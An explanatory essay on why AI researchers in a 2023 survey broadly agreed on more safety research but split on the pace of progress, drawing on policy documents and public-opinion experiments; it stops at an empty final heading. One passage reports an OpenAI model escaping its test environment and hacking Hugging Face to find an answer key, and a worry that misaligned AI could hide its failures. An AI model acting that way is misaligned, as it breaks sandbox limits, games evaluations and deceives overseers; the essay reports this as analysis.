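# Why AI experts agree on more safety research but disagree on the pace of AI progress

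## The two survey results and how they were obtained

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rather than to make them more capable. In October 2023, in the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, 70% of those who answered a question on safety research wanted society to give it more priority. Those who answered a question on the speed of AI progress were divided, with 35% preferring slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

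Many of these researchers think the risks need more work but apparently do not want more time to do it, which is a little odd.

Capabilities research, the counterpart of safety research, aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. A team that trains a model to write better computer code is doing capabilities research, and a team that looks for ways to tell whether the model's explanations of its own behaviour are true is doing safety research. Much work falls between the two. "Pace" here means both how fast the most advanced AI systems improve and how fast people want them to improve. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as outperforming people at every task. Timelines are separate from preferences about pace, since a researcher can expect human-level AI within ten years and still wish it would take thirty.

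The figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which ran the survey with various collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, but the results reflect opinion in the autumn of 2023.

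### How AI Impacts ran the survey

The team used publication at leading venues to identify people who do high-level AI research. For the 2023 round, it collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. The 2022 round had only 738 respondents because the team contacted just a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML.

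The team had too many questions for a busy researcher to answer, so it gave each person a random selection, which took a median of about 16 minutes. About half of the respondents (1,329) answered the question on safety research, and about a quarter (675) answered the question on pace. Both groups are therefore random draws from the same 2,778 people, which matters when the two results are combined.

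### The question on safety research

Before asking any questions, the team defined safety research for respondents as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. The definition excluded any reduction in risk that comes from making systems more capable. For example, if a driving system has fewer crashes simply because it drives better, the work that improved it does not count as safety research.

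This is a broad definition, and the examples make it broader. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, list the four that every respondent saw:

- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness;
- research on long-term existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future;
- formal verification of AI systems, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification;
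- policy research on how to get the most public benefit from AI.

Half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, on finding and reducing bias in AI models, which the team had added in 2023. It made no detectable difference to the answers (p = 0.56), so the team pooled the two versions.

The survey asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research" and had respondents answer "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), reports that of 1,329 people, 34% chose "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same", 6% "less" and 2% "much less". Those who wanted more outnumbered those who wanted less by almost nine to one. This was unusual agreement for a survey in which answers to most questions varied widely.

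However, respondents agreed only on the direction of change. They were given no figure for how much priority safety research had in 2023, so each had to make their own estimate. One person may have had in mind doubling a small budget and another moving many staff inside the AI companies, and both would have ticked "more". The question also did not specify whether "prioritize" referred to money, people or attention. The definition of safety research was broad enough for respondents to have quite different work in mind, and they were less enthusiastic about at least one part of it. In general, they did not rate work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, as more valuable than work on other problems in AI.

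The question's wording barely changed over seven years, which makes the results easier to compare. In 2016, 49% of 167 respondents wanted more priority for safety research. Grace (2022), which announced the second round, gives 69%; the journal paper, which also covers that round, gives 68%, from 263 answers. With samples this small, chance could move the 2016 figure by seven or eight points either way and the 2022 figure by five or six. The rise of nearly twenty points between them is too large to put down to chance. The change from 2022 to 2023 could be due to chance, so it is better to treat those two results as the same. AI Impacts notes that about a third of respondents asked for "much more" in both 2022 and 2023, more than double the share in 2016.

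A separate survey helps to date the rise. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and some had taken part in the 2016 survey. A large majority (68%) again wanted safety research to have higher priority.

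Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the definition after talking to people who work in the field. They defined safety research as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The examples were all technical: making algorithms interpretable, making systems cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and matching a system's behaviour to its operator's true intentions. Existential risk and public policy did not appear. The question also listed who might prioritize the research (the tech industry, academia and governments), and respondents could answer "I don't know".

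| Survey | Whom the researchers sampled | People | Wanted more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, AI Impacts | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 167 answers | 49% |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 respondents in all | 68% |
| 2022, AI Impacts | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 263 answers | 68% |
| 2023, AI Impacts | authors at six venues | 1,329 answers | 70% |

In the table, the whole increase comes before the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT brought AI risk into the newspapers. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their new definition could account for some of the difference from 2016, and engineers may find a narrower, more technical description of safety easier to support. The 2019 result is fairly good evidence that the 70% doesn't depend on a broad list of examples, since researchers who saw only technical examples were about as favourable as those whose list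 included policy and bias.

The 2019 survey is only a partly independent check on the 2016 survey. Two of its authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the earlier survey, and the team deliberately copied that survey's sampling. The 2019 survey confirms that the answer holds when the question is worded differently, but it provides little evidence about researchers who do not publish at these conferences.

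### The question on pace

There is much less evidence for the result on pace. Grace and colleagues report answers on pace only for 2023, and none of the governance questions that Zhang and colleagues published covers it. Later surveys have included differently worded questions about pace, but the split compared with the 70% comes from one question in one year.

Respondents had to say what rate of global AI progress "over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They were told to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally" and could choose one of five speeds or "other".

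| Preferred rate of progress | Share | People (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

AI Impacts gives the shares in the last column as percentages of 675 responses, but they are almost certainly percentages of 646. They correspond exactly to whole numbers of people out of 646, but not out of 675, and Grace and colleagues confirm that they excluded the 29 people who chose "other", which leaves 646. This small correction affects the arithmetic below.

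Slower progress was preferred by 34.7% of respondents and faster progress by 38.4%. With 646 people, that gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the field leans towards acceleration. The difference at the extremes is harder to dismiss, because three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower". Still, four in five respondents chose either the current speed or one step faster or slower, so most of them disagreed only about whether to adjust the speed, and many wanted no change.

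Respondents were instructed to assume that any change in speed would apply to all projects. Those who followed this instruction had to set aside a common argument against slowing down, which is that if one company or country holds back, others will overtake it and the world will end up with the same technology in less careful hands. Fear of losing a race therefore should not explain why 65.3% preferred the current speed or a faster one.

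For the same reason, the 34.7% cannot be read as support for any policy. A researcher could be happiest with slower progress and still oppose every law or treaty meant to achieve it, because they think it unworkable or likely to bind only conscientious developers. The answer options did not include a pause, meaning a deliberate, temporary halt to some kind of AI development. The term "AI progress" is also vague, so someone who counts better interpretability as AI progress might choose "faster" partly for the sake of safety.

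In the preprint's abstract, Grace and colleagues report both the disagreement on the pace of AI progress and the "broad agreement" on safety research. The journal abstract includes only the agreement, and the disagreement now appears only in the body of the paper. Anyone who reads only the journal abstract will think the field is more united than the survey found.

### Who answered and who did not

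Five out of six of the researchers with working addresses never responded, and if their views differ from those of the researchers who did, both results are inaccurate. A common concern is that surveys about the future of AI attract people who already worry about it. That concern is reasonable here because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grantmakers with a long-standing interest in AI risk, funded the survey.

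The team took several steps against this. Its invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and it sent at least four reminders. It also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone. Payment helps because it brings in people who want the $50 but aren't particularly interested in the topic. However, the emails linked to the earlier surveys and included some of the authors' names, so a curious recipient could work out what the survey would ask about.

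Afterwards the team compared random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, using public information about them. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Respondents showed little sign of avoiding questions, as an average of 96% of those who saw each opinion question answered it.

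The shortage of industry researchers is the most problematic of these gaps, because companies build most frontier AI (the most capable systems that exist or are in development). The team checked whether respondents' personal characteristics were linked to their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and how well it would turn out, and mostly found no significant link. It reports no such check for the questions on safety research and pace. Industry researchers might well prefer a faster pace than academics do, but the published results don't show whether this is so.

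Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that people with an ideological stake did not dominate the sample. It is decent evidence, but it does not entirely rule out a skewed sample, because respondents who had thought more about the matter were also more worried. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

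If the whole pool of researchers were evenly divided on whether safety research needs more priority, supporters would have to respond about 2.3 times as often as everyone else to produce a 70 to 30 split. The widest gap the team found between any two groups, the one for industry, was about 1.6 to 1, and such a gap distorts the result only to the extent that the groups hold different opinions. So the majority for safety research is probably real, even if 70% is a few points too high. The balance between "faster" and "slower" is less secure. A modest difference in who responded could reverse it, although only a large one could produce anything like a consensus.

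### How far the two answers overlap

The two results do not by themselves show what supporters of safety research think about pace. But they do rule out the possibility that most of these supporters want AI to slow down and that the other 30% of respondents are the ones who want it to speed up.

Of the researchers surveyed, 70% want more safety research and 65.3% do not want slower progress, meaning they prefer the current speed or something faster. At least 35.3% must hold both views, because only 30% do not want more safety research, and the 65.3% cannot all fit within that 30%. More generally, if *S* is the share wanting more safety research and *N* the share not wanting slower progress, the overlap is at least *S* + *N* − 100%, which is 70% + 65.3% − 100% = 35.3%.

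So at least half of the people who want more safety research (35.3 out of 70) do not want AI progress to slow down. The overlap between these two groups could be as large as 65.3%, in which case nearly all the supporters of more research would be content with the current speed or want faster progress. If opinions on research and pace were unrelated, the overlap would be 45.7%, or about two supporters in three. The actual overlap is probably between that figure and the minimum, since people who are worried about AI have reason to want both more research and slower progress, but this is a guess because the survey papers don't report how the two opinions are related.

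By the same reasoning, at least 8.4% of researchers want both more safety research and faster AI progress. The share who want more safety research and slower progress is at least 4.7% and at most 34.7%.

The overlap estimate depends on the 1,329 people who answered one question and the 675 who answered the other representing the same population. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable, but sampling error still puts the minimum overlap between about 31% and 40%. Counting the 29 "other" answers as neither for nor against slowing down would lower the central figure to 32.5%. "Half of the supporters" is therefore approximate. The overlap is large in every case, so a researcher's support for more safety research is a poor predictor of their view on pace.

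Such an agreement may be a sound conclusion that people reach from different starting points, because safety research is worth having whether AI advances quickly or slowly. It may be a compromise that people on all sides can accept because they give up little. Or it may be a way of putting off the decision on pace, since everyone can agree to call for more research without changing the speed of AI progress.

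## The view that safety research is worth more at any pace

The most favourable reading of the agreement is that people who disagree about how fast AI should advance each have a good reason to want more safety research, so their disagreement about pace does not weaken the case for it. Most of this reading holds up when examined closely.

The published survey results do not include respondents' reasons, so the reasons below come from people who have argued publicly about pace. Nobody knows how many of the surveyed researchers share these reasons.

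### Three reasons for the same conclusion

The Trump administration wants AI to advance quickly. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the White House, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, promises to remove regulation that gets in the way, and sums up its policy on data centres and power stations as "Build, Baby, Build!" It also calls for investment in interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research studies why a model produces the output it does. Control research looks for ways to stop a system doing harm even if its aims are wrong, and robustness research aims to make systems behave reliably on unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

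The White House gives a practical reason. Developers often "cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", so they cannot predict its behaviour well, and that makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives depend on it. Breakthroughs in this research would leave the country "better able to use AI systems to their fullest potential". The plan also lists distrust among the reasons sectors such as healthcare have been slow to adopt AI. On this view, safety research is part of moving fast, because armies and hospitals will not rely on a system they cannot trust.

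The White House recommends setting up a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, prioritizing the three subjects in the next national plan for AI research, and holding a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems. The passage gives no budget or deadline for any of these.

Some analysts in Washington would go further for similar reasons. In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan by the think tank Center for a New American Security, Janet Egan comments on the provisions for AI incidents. She notes that a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress in nuclear energy, and warns that a large AI incident could do the same to public trust in AI. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, welcomes the plan's push for speed but lists interpretability among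 the plan's "high-stakes gaps", even though the plan has a passage on the subject.

Other researchers expect AI to change society gradually, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want a "broad portfolio of defenses" against AI risks. Alignment is "only one part" of it, and they say the most neglected part is resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand the harm AI does cause. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, in which case much of the danger would remain even if a few careful companies aligned their models.

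Kapoor and colleagues also want better testing. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI systems have improved rapidly on those. The three plan to run frequent tests on long, messy tasks, including open-ended research, for early warning of what AI might do. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can "buy valuable time", but they criticise people who treat slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

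The case for slower progress comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, and companies make their AI research public. According to the scenario's July 2026 announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence arrives in 2040 under this plan and would have arrived in 2030 without it.

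The decade-long delay would be largely for research. The group thinks the industry has "no remotely adequate plan" for controlling superintelligence. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo said a delay would give society "more time to solve the various problems" that superintelligence represents.

Kokotajlo gave a fuller explanation in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in reducing AI risk. He argues that developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps start some training again with a different design, all of which adds to the delay. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in ten years, but thinks a very large number of trustworthy AI researchers, running at a hundred times human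 speed, might do it in a few.

These camps agree on some specific areas of safety research. The White House names interpretability, control and robustness. The AI Futures Project's strategy for alignment, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, starts with control systems in which separately trained AIs monitor one another while adversarial teams keep testing the defences, and then moves on to interpretability and better training. The administration and the project would therefore fund some of the same work, although the administration wants to win the AI race and the project wants to end it. Their reasons are also similar, and a White House official could have made much the same argument as Kokotajlo, who told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and added that people who want the benefits of AI growth have to avoid the risks.

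Kapoor and colleagues share the interest in testing, but they would probably put additional money into resilience before alignment. Whether that counts as agreement depends on how broadly one defines safety research.

### The argument from robustness

A more general argument covers all three camps. It is an argument from robustness, in the sense that its conclusion holds whichever of several disputed assumptions is true (a different sense from the robustness of an AI system). It has four premises:

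1. The risk from AI is not negligible.
2. Research can reduce that risk.
3. Society does too little of this research now.
4. The first three premises hold at every pace under discussion.

If all four are true, society should do more safety research, and people can accept this before they settle how fast AI should advance.

Few people in this debate put the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero. TIME's *Katja Grace* reports that a majority of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Kokotajlo's estimate is far higher. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies keep racing.

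The argument works with much smaller numbers than these. Suppose the chance of extinction is only 0.5% and research would cut it by a tenth, or 0.05 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, that saves four million lives in expectation. This premise is the safest of the four because even people who distrust this kind of multiplication, or who think the chance of extinction is zero, can accept it on the White House's grounds, since an unpredictable military system is dangerous even if it doesn't threaten the whole species.

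Whether research can reduce the risk is harder to establish. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say how. They mostly talked about technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. They were most excited about research on interpretability, tests that study a model's behaviour from outside, and governance.

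In the interviews, experts described ways that research could help, but their answers are weak evidence that it will. McLean asked them to assume that the catastrophe had been averted, and all of them already took existential risk from AI seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, and its leaders are among the best-known people who doubt that alignment research can succeed in time.

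Engineers usually make things safer by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, which works only if they notice the failure. Kokotajlo and his interviewer discussed a case in which an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. OpenAI can learn from that failure because people noticed it. Kokotajlo worries more about failures that nobody notices, since a capable AI system with the wrong aims might conceal them until it no longer had to.

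Research could then produce a method that passes every available test and still fails, and a company that trusted the method might take bigger risks than before. So the premise is well supported for failures people can observe and much less well supported for hidden ones. But the argument only requires research to help on balance, and it would be strange if learning how these systems work did not help at all.

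**Whether society does too little.** This premise combines two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the problems remain unsolved, which people across the debate accept. The White House, for example, wrote that the inner workings of frontier AI "are poorly understood".

The other claim, that extra effort would achieve something, does not follow from the first. A problem can stay unsolved because researchers lack something other than money or colleagues. Kokotajlo thinks that secrecy is one such obstacle, and that safety research would go much better if companies published how they train their models. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the AI Futures Project's version of this, in which, to a first approximation, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. If access is the bottleneck,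 doubling the number of outside researchers under today's secrecy might achieve little.

The survey is some evidence for the premise, but TIME went too far in writing that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In 2023, 22% answered "about the same", and many of them may have thought the risk was real but current efforts were adequate. The respondents were also judging the effort of 2023, so using their answers today assumes that the research has not caught up with the problem since then. That is plausible, given how much more capable AI has become, but it cannot be established from a 2023 survey.

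People who plan for very different speeds of AI progress tend to include safety research in their plans. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorts these plans into two broad kinds. ("SURA" is his name for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness.) One kind aims for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, and would use some of the time for alignment research. The other assumes the race continues. In that case, the more careful companies would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals lasts, and would "burn the lead" on alignment research with help from AI systems close to superintelligence.

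One plan might allow thirty years and the other two months, but both would spend at least some of that time on alignment. According to Alexander, most people in AI safety thought a global pause unlikely until about 2023 and prepared for a race. After ChatGPT, they put more effort into getting a pause. Alignment research had a place in both periods.

The premise does fail at the extremes. Some of the people Alexander describes want to strengthen a pause until it can last indefinitely, and if nobody ever builds superintelligence, knowing how to align it is of little use. At the other end, Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed. He compares safety measures to seat belts and airbags, which add to the cost of a car. AI safety measures also take time, and developers moving as fast as possible have none to spare, so research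 might produce good methods that nobody uses.

The premise looks sound between those extremes, although the best research depends on the pace. With six months left, it would make sense to work on monitoring existing systems, whereas thirty years would give researchers time to look for a theory of how to build safe ones.

McLean's interviews show the same pattern as the survey. When McLean asked what mistakes the safety movement had made, some experts named its advocacy of a pause, which they thought was unhelpful, and others named its support for the leading AI companies, which they believed had fuelled a race. These experts all take the danger seriously, and most of them work on reducing it, but they still disagree about pace. The same disagreement among researchers in general is therefore not a sign of confusion.

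### An example with invented figures

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if AI advances fast and 12% if it advances slowly, and that more safety research would remove a tenth of the risk either way.

| | Risk without added research | Risk with added research | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pace | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Slow pace | 12% | 10.8% | 1.2 points |
| Extra risk from going fast | 8 points | 7.2 points | |

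The research lowers the risk at both paces, so anyone who accepts these figures should want it, provided the cost is reasonable. It lowers the risk more at the fast pace because there is more risk to remove, so people who favour speed have, if anything, a stronger reason to pay for it than people who favour a slower pace.

The research does not settle how fast to go. Going slowly is still 7.2 points safer, and whether that is worth the wait depends on what people would lose by waiting, such as earlier cures for diseases. Two people could agree on every figure in the table and choose different paces because they value those benefits differently.

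The argument leaves the choice of pace open, but more research can tip a close decision towards speed. Without the added research, going fast adds 8 points of risk, so someone who would accept up to 7.5 points for the benefits of speed prefers the slow pace. The research lowers the added risk to 7.2 points, and the same person then prefers the fast pace.

That result depends on the research being equally effective at both paces, which Kokotajlo would dispute. If research needs time to work, it might remove only 2% of the risk at the fast pace and 25% at the slow one. The risk would then fall from 20% to 19.6% at the fast pace and from 12% to 9% at the slow one. Research still helps in both cases, but the extra risk from going fast grows from 8 points to 10.6, which strengthens the case for slowing down. People who agree that research helps at any pace can therefore still disagree about how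 much it helps at each, and that matters a good deal for which pace they favor.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that safety research doesn't take money and people away from better uses. The table leaves this out, because it compares added research with doing nothing. Suppose the same resources could instead strengthen society's defences and remove a fifth of the risk, bringing it down to 16% at the fast pace and 9.6% at the slow one. Moving them from defences into safety research would then raise the risk by 2 percentage points at the fast pace and 1.2 at the slow one.

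The concern that safety research could displace other valuable work is worth taking seriously, partly because Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience the most neglected defence. Alexander also describes a choice between kinds of work. Educating politicians and developing the technology to verify a treaty would help bring about a global pause, while stronger alignment teams at careful companies would help if the race continues. A talented person can't do all of these at once. But this concern doesn't apply if the resources come from something less valuable, and people who think the risk is serious can usually find such a source.

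The second condition is that the research does not itself change the pace. Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning a dominance argument, in which one option is the right choice because it is better in every possible situation. The reasoning is valid only if the choice doesn't affect which situation comes about. For example, a student might reason that they will be happier having skipped revision for an exam, whether they pass or fail. This is a bad argument because skipping revision makes failure more likely.

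The invented figures show how large an effect on pace would have to be. Suppose that without added research the fast and slow paces are equally likely, so that the overall risk is 16%, halfway between 20% and 12%. If the research leaves those odds alone, the overall risk falls to 14.4%. If it makes the fast pace more likely, some of the gain disappears. Writing *q* for the chance of the fast pace once the research exists, the overall risk is

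10.8% + 7.2% × *q*

and this reaches 16% when *q* is about 0.72. On these figures, then, the research does net harm only if it raises the chance of the fast pace from 50% to more than 72%. A smaller effect on pace would reduce the benefit without wiping it out. If research were less effective, or the gap between the paces wider, a smaller push would be enough to do harm.

The White House's case for safety research is in tension with this condition. The White House wants interpretability and control because they would allow more use of AI, and wider use brings in revenue that can pay for further development. People who want faster AI progress may therefore support safety research partly because they expect it to speed up development, and some researchers argue that earlier safety work already has.

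The AI Futures Project also expects research to affect pace, and welcomes this. Its plan allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, so successful research would end the pause. That also breaks the condition, but it is harmless if the researchers really have solved the problem.

### Advancing protective technologies first

Much of this argument is based on differential technology development, which means trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if every possible technology arrives in the end. For example, it is better to have a vaccine before an engineered virus than after it. This is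 his answer to the common claim that it is futile to resist a technology because someone will develop it eventually.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research policy in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend that governments and funders consider how technologies affect one another's risks, and then influence the order in which they are developed. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, as alignment methods would. A defensive technology limits the harm the risky technology can do to others, as better protection against AI-assisted hacking would. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, as an AI system that only designs drugs might if it were used instead of a more general one. Under this scheme, alignment and the resilience that Kapoor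 and colleagues want are parts of the same strategy.

In a hypothetical timeline, a dangerous AI capability arrives in ten years and a reliable way to control it in twelve, leaving the world exposed for two years. If extra research brings the control method forward by three years, to year nine, there is no exposure. If AI advances faster and the capability arrives in year five, the same research cuts the exposure from seven years to four. The research helps in both cases, as the argument from robustness requires, but at the faster pace it does not eliminate the exposure.

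Research that speeds up both technologies equally does not help in this way, because the gap between their arrival dates stays the same. If a discovery brought the capability and the control method forward by three years each, they would arrive in years seven and nine, and the world would still be exposed for two years, only sooner. Some safety organisations restrict what they work on for this reason. According to its *Research Projects* page, the Center for AI Safety avoids research that makes models safer by making them more capable in general, to ensure that its work "differentially improves the safety of AI systems". The AI Impacts survey's definition of safety research makes a similar distinction.

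Bostrom's principle, however, was to slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones. In the example, delaying the capability by three years would close the two-year gap just as well as developing the control method sooner. Most of the surveyed researchers support speeding up protective technologies, at least in the form of safety research. The closest survey question to slowing down dangerous ones was about the pace of AI progress, and only about a third preferred it slower.

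## The view that the agreement is a compromise that costs little

Researchers can support more safety research without accepting slower progress or anything else they dislike. The 70% may therefore support it only because it is the smallest change that everyone can accept.

Suppose a committee of AI researchers who disagree about pace had to write a joint proposal that any member could veto. Members who want faster progress would veto a pause, and those who want a slowdown would veto a promise never to slow down. A rule that AI companies must devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety might last a little longer, but a member from a company would veto it after working out what the company would lose. A call for more safety research would pass, because it would neither slow progress nor stop members from arguing for a slowdown, and it would not specify how much money to spend,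 who would pay or by when. Some members might even benefit, since much of any new research money would go to people like them.

The supporters may still be sincere, since someone can want more safety research and be unwilling to give up much for it.

Nobody can tell from the survey results alone whether this explanation or the argument from robustness is right, because both predict that a large majority of experts will support more safety research and that experts will disagree about the pace of AI progress. They differ over what would happen if more research meant giving up something else. The argument from robustness predicts that most supporters would still favor the research if the sacrifice were moderate, because they think it is worth having at any pace of progress. This explanation predicts that many would stop supporting it, because they favor it only when they have to give up nothing.

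### Valence issues and position issues

In the 1950s the economist Anthony Downs described elections as a contest along a line. Each voter has a favourite point on it, such as a preferred degree of government intervention in the economy, and parties choose their own points to attract voters. In *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, Donald Stokes (1963) objected that this model fits the evidence about voters and politicians poorly, partly because many issues don't have a range of positions to choose from.

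Stokes used the term "position issues" for issues on which people want different policies. Prohibition was one, since some voters wanted to ban alcohol and others did not. On a valence issue, nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as prosperity or honest government, and parties compete over who can deliver it.

Making AI less dangerous is a valence issue, meaning one where nearly everyone wants the same outcome. Safety research is a means to that outcome, and people can doubt that it works or that more is needed. But survey respondents could ask for more of it without saying what society should have less of, so the question was close to a valence issue. Pace is a position issue, meaning one where people want different outcomes. AI progress cannot be both faster and slower, so respondents who chose one gave up the other.

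The contrast between the two questions isn't absolute. Prioritizing something means putting it ahead of something else, and some respondents may have considered what would get less priority. The question on pace also didn't require respondents to spell out tradeoffs, since nobody who chose "somewhat slower" had to say which medical advances they would wait longer for. But the options on pace exclude one another, so disagreement is visible even when respondents don't have to weigh what they would give up.

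In the same survey, Grace and colleagues report that 54% of those who answered called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, a rating they could give to many problems at once. When asked to compare, respondents did not generally rate work on alignment above work on other problems. This is what one would expect if much of the support for safety research involved giving up little, but it is weak evidence, because some respondents may have thought the work important but premature.

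### How support changes when a question mentions the cost

Researchers who study opinion on public spending know that people tend to favour both higher spending and lower taxes until someone asks them to choose. A survey question can require respondents to give up one thing to get another, and experiments can measure how much this changes their answers.

One such experiment was about education, a very popular cause. In spring 2014 a survey company telephoned 8,905 randomly chosen adults in Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly divided them into four equal groups and gave each group a different version of a question about raising government spending on education. *Public Opinion and the Acceptance and Feasibility of Educational Reforms* (Busemeyer, Lergetporer and Woessmann, 2017) reports the results.

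| Cost mentioned in the question | Support for more spending on education |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Higher taxes | 53% |
| Higher public debt | 42% |
| Cuts in other areas, such as pensions | 27% |

Respondents were randomly assigned to hear one version or the other, so the wording must account for nearly all of the difference. Support fell by almost two thirds when the money had to come from something else that people valued. On a separate, more specific question in the same survey, only 8% of respondents would accept pension cuts to pay for a 10% rise in education spending.

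Mentioning a price also revealed a disagreement. When the question included no cost, age made little or no difference to the answers. When the money had to come from pensions, people with young children at home still favoured spending more on education, but elderly people strongly opposed it. AI researchers might divide in the same way if safety research meant slower progress. Those who already want a slowdown would gladly accept this and many of the others would not, so the answers on safety research would start to look like the answers on pace.

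In another experiment that Busemeyer and colleagues describe, researchers in Germany and the United States told some respondents how much the government already spent on schools, which in Germany was €6,400 per student per year. Support for an increase fell from 71% to 50% in Germany and from 60% to 43% in the United States. In a third group, who also learned that the increase would come from taxes, support was only 30% and 26%. The spending figure had the largest effect on people who had underestimated it.

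The AI researchers also had no such figure, but it could have made them want more safety research or less. Someone who had overestimated the amount of safety research, for example, would presumably want more of it after learning the true figure.

If support for safety research fell in the same proportions as support for education did in the eight countries, 70% would become about 50% with a tax rise and about 26% with cuts elsewhere. This is only an illustration, because researchers answering a question about their own field may already have thought about the cost, and safety research is far cheaper than a school system.

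Mentioning a cost does not always reduce support. *Tax Constraints, Social Policy Preferences, and Support for Redistribution* (2018) reports an experiment in which a random part of a German online panel read a reminder that more spending might require a tax increase. The reminder lowered support for unemployment benefits and for reducing income differences, but had no detectable effect on support for pensions, health care or long-term care. The study's explanation is that nearly everyone expects to be old or ill at some point, while many people never expect to be unemployed.

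I would not count on support for safety research staying as strong as support for health care, even though the research would protect everyone. People know from experience what a hospital does for them, but the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe is much harder to see.

Who pays also matters. According to PsyPost's *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay or the costs are hidden*, support for public pre-kindergarten programmes in one American study fell by nearly 30 percentage points when the proposal raised taxes at all income levels. Packages that put the cost on the very wealthy were the most popular. AI researchers may likewise have pictured governments or rich companies paying for safety research, rather than their own laboratories.

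Even so, 53% of the Europeans wanted more education spending when it meant higher taxes. *Investing in education in Europe*, a paper on the same survey, concludes that public demand for education is not just "cheap talk". So if a majority supports something when no trade-off is mentioned, some or even most of them may still support it when one is, but their first answers don't show how many.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

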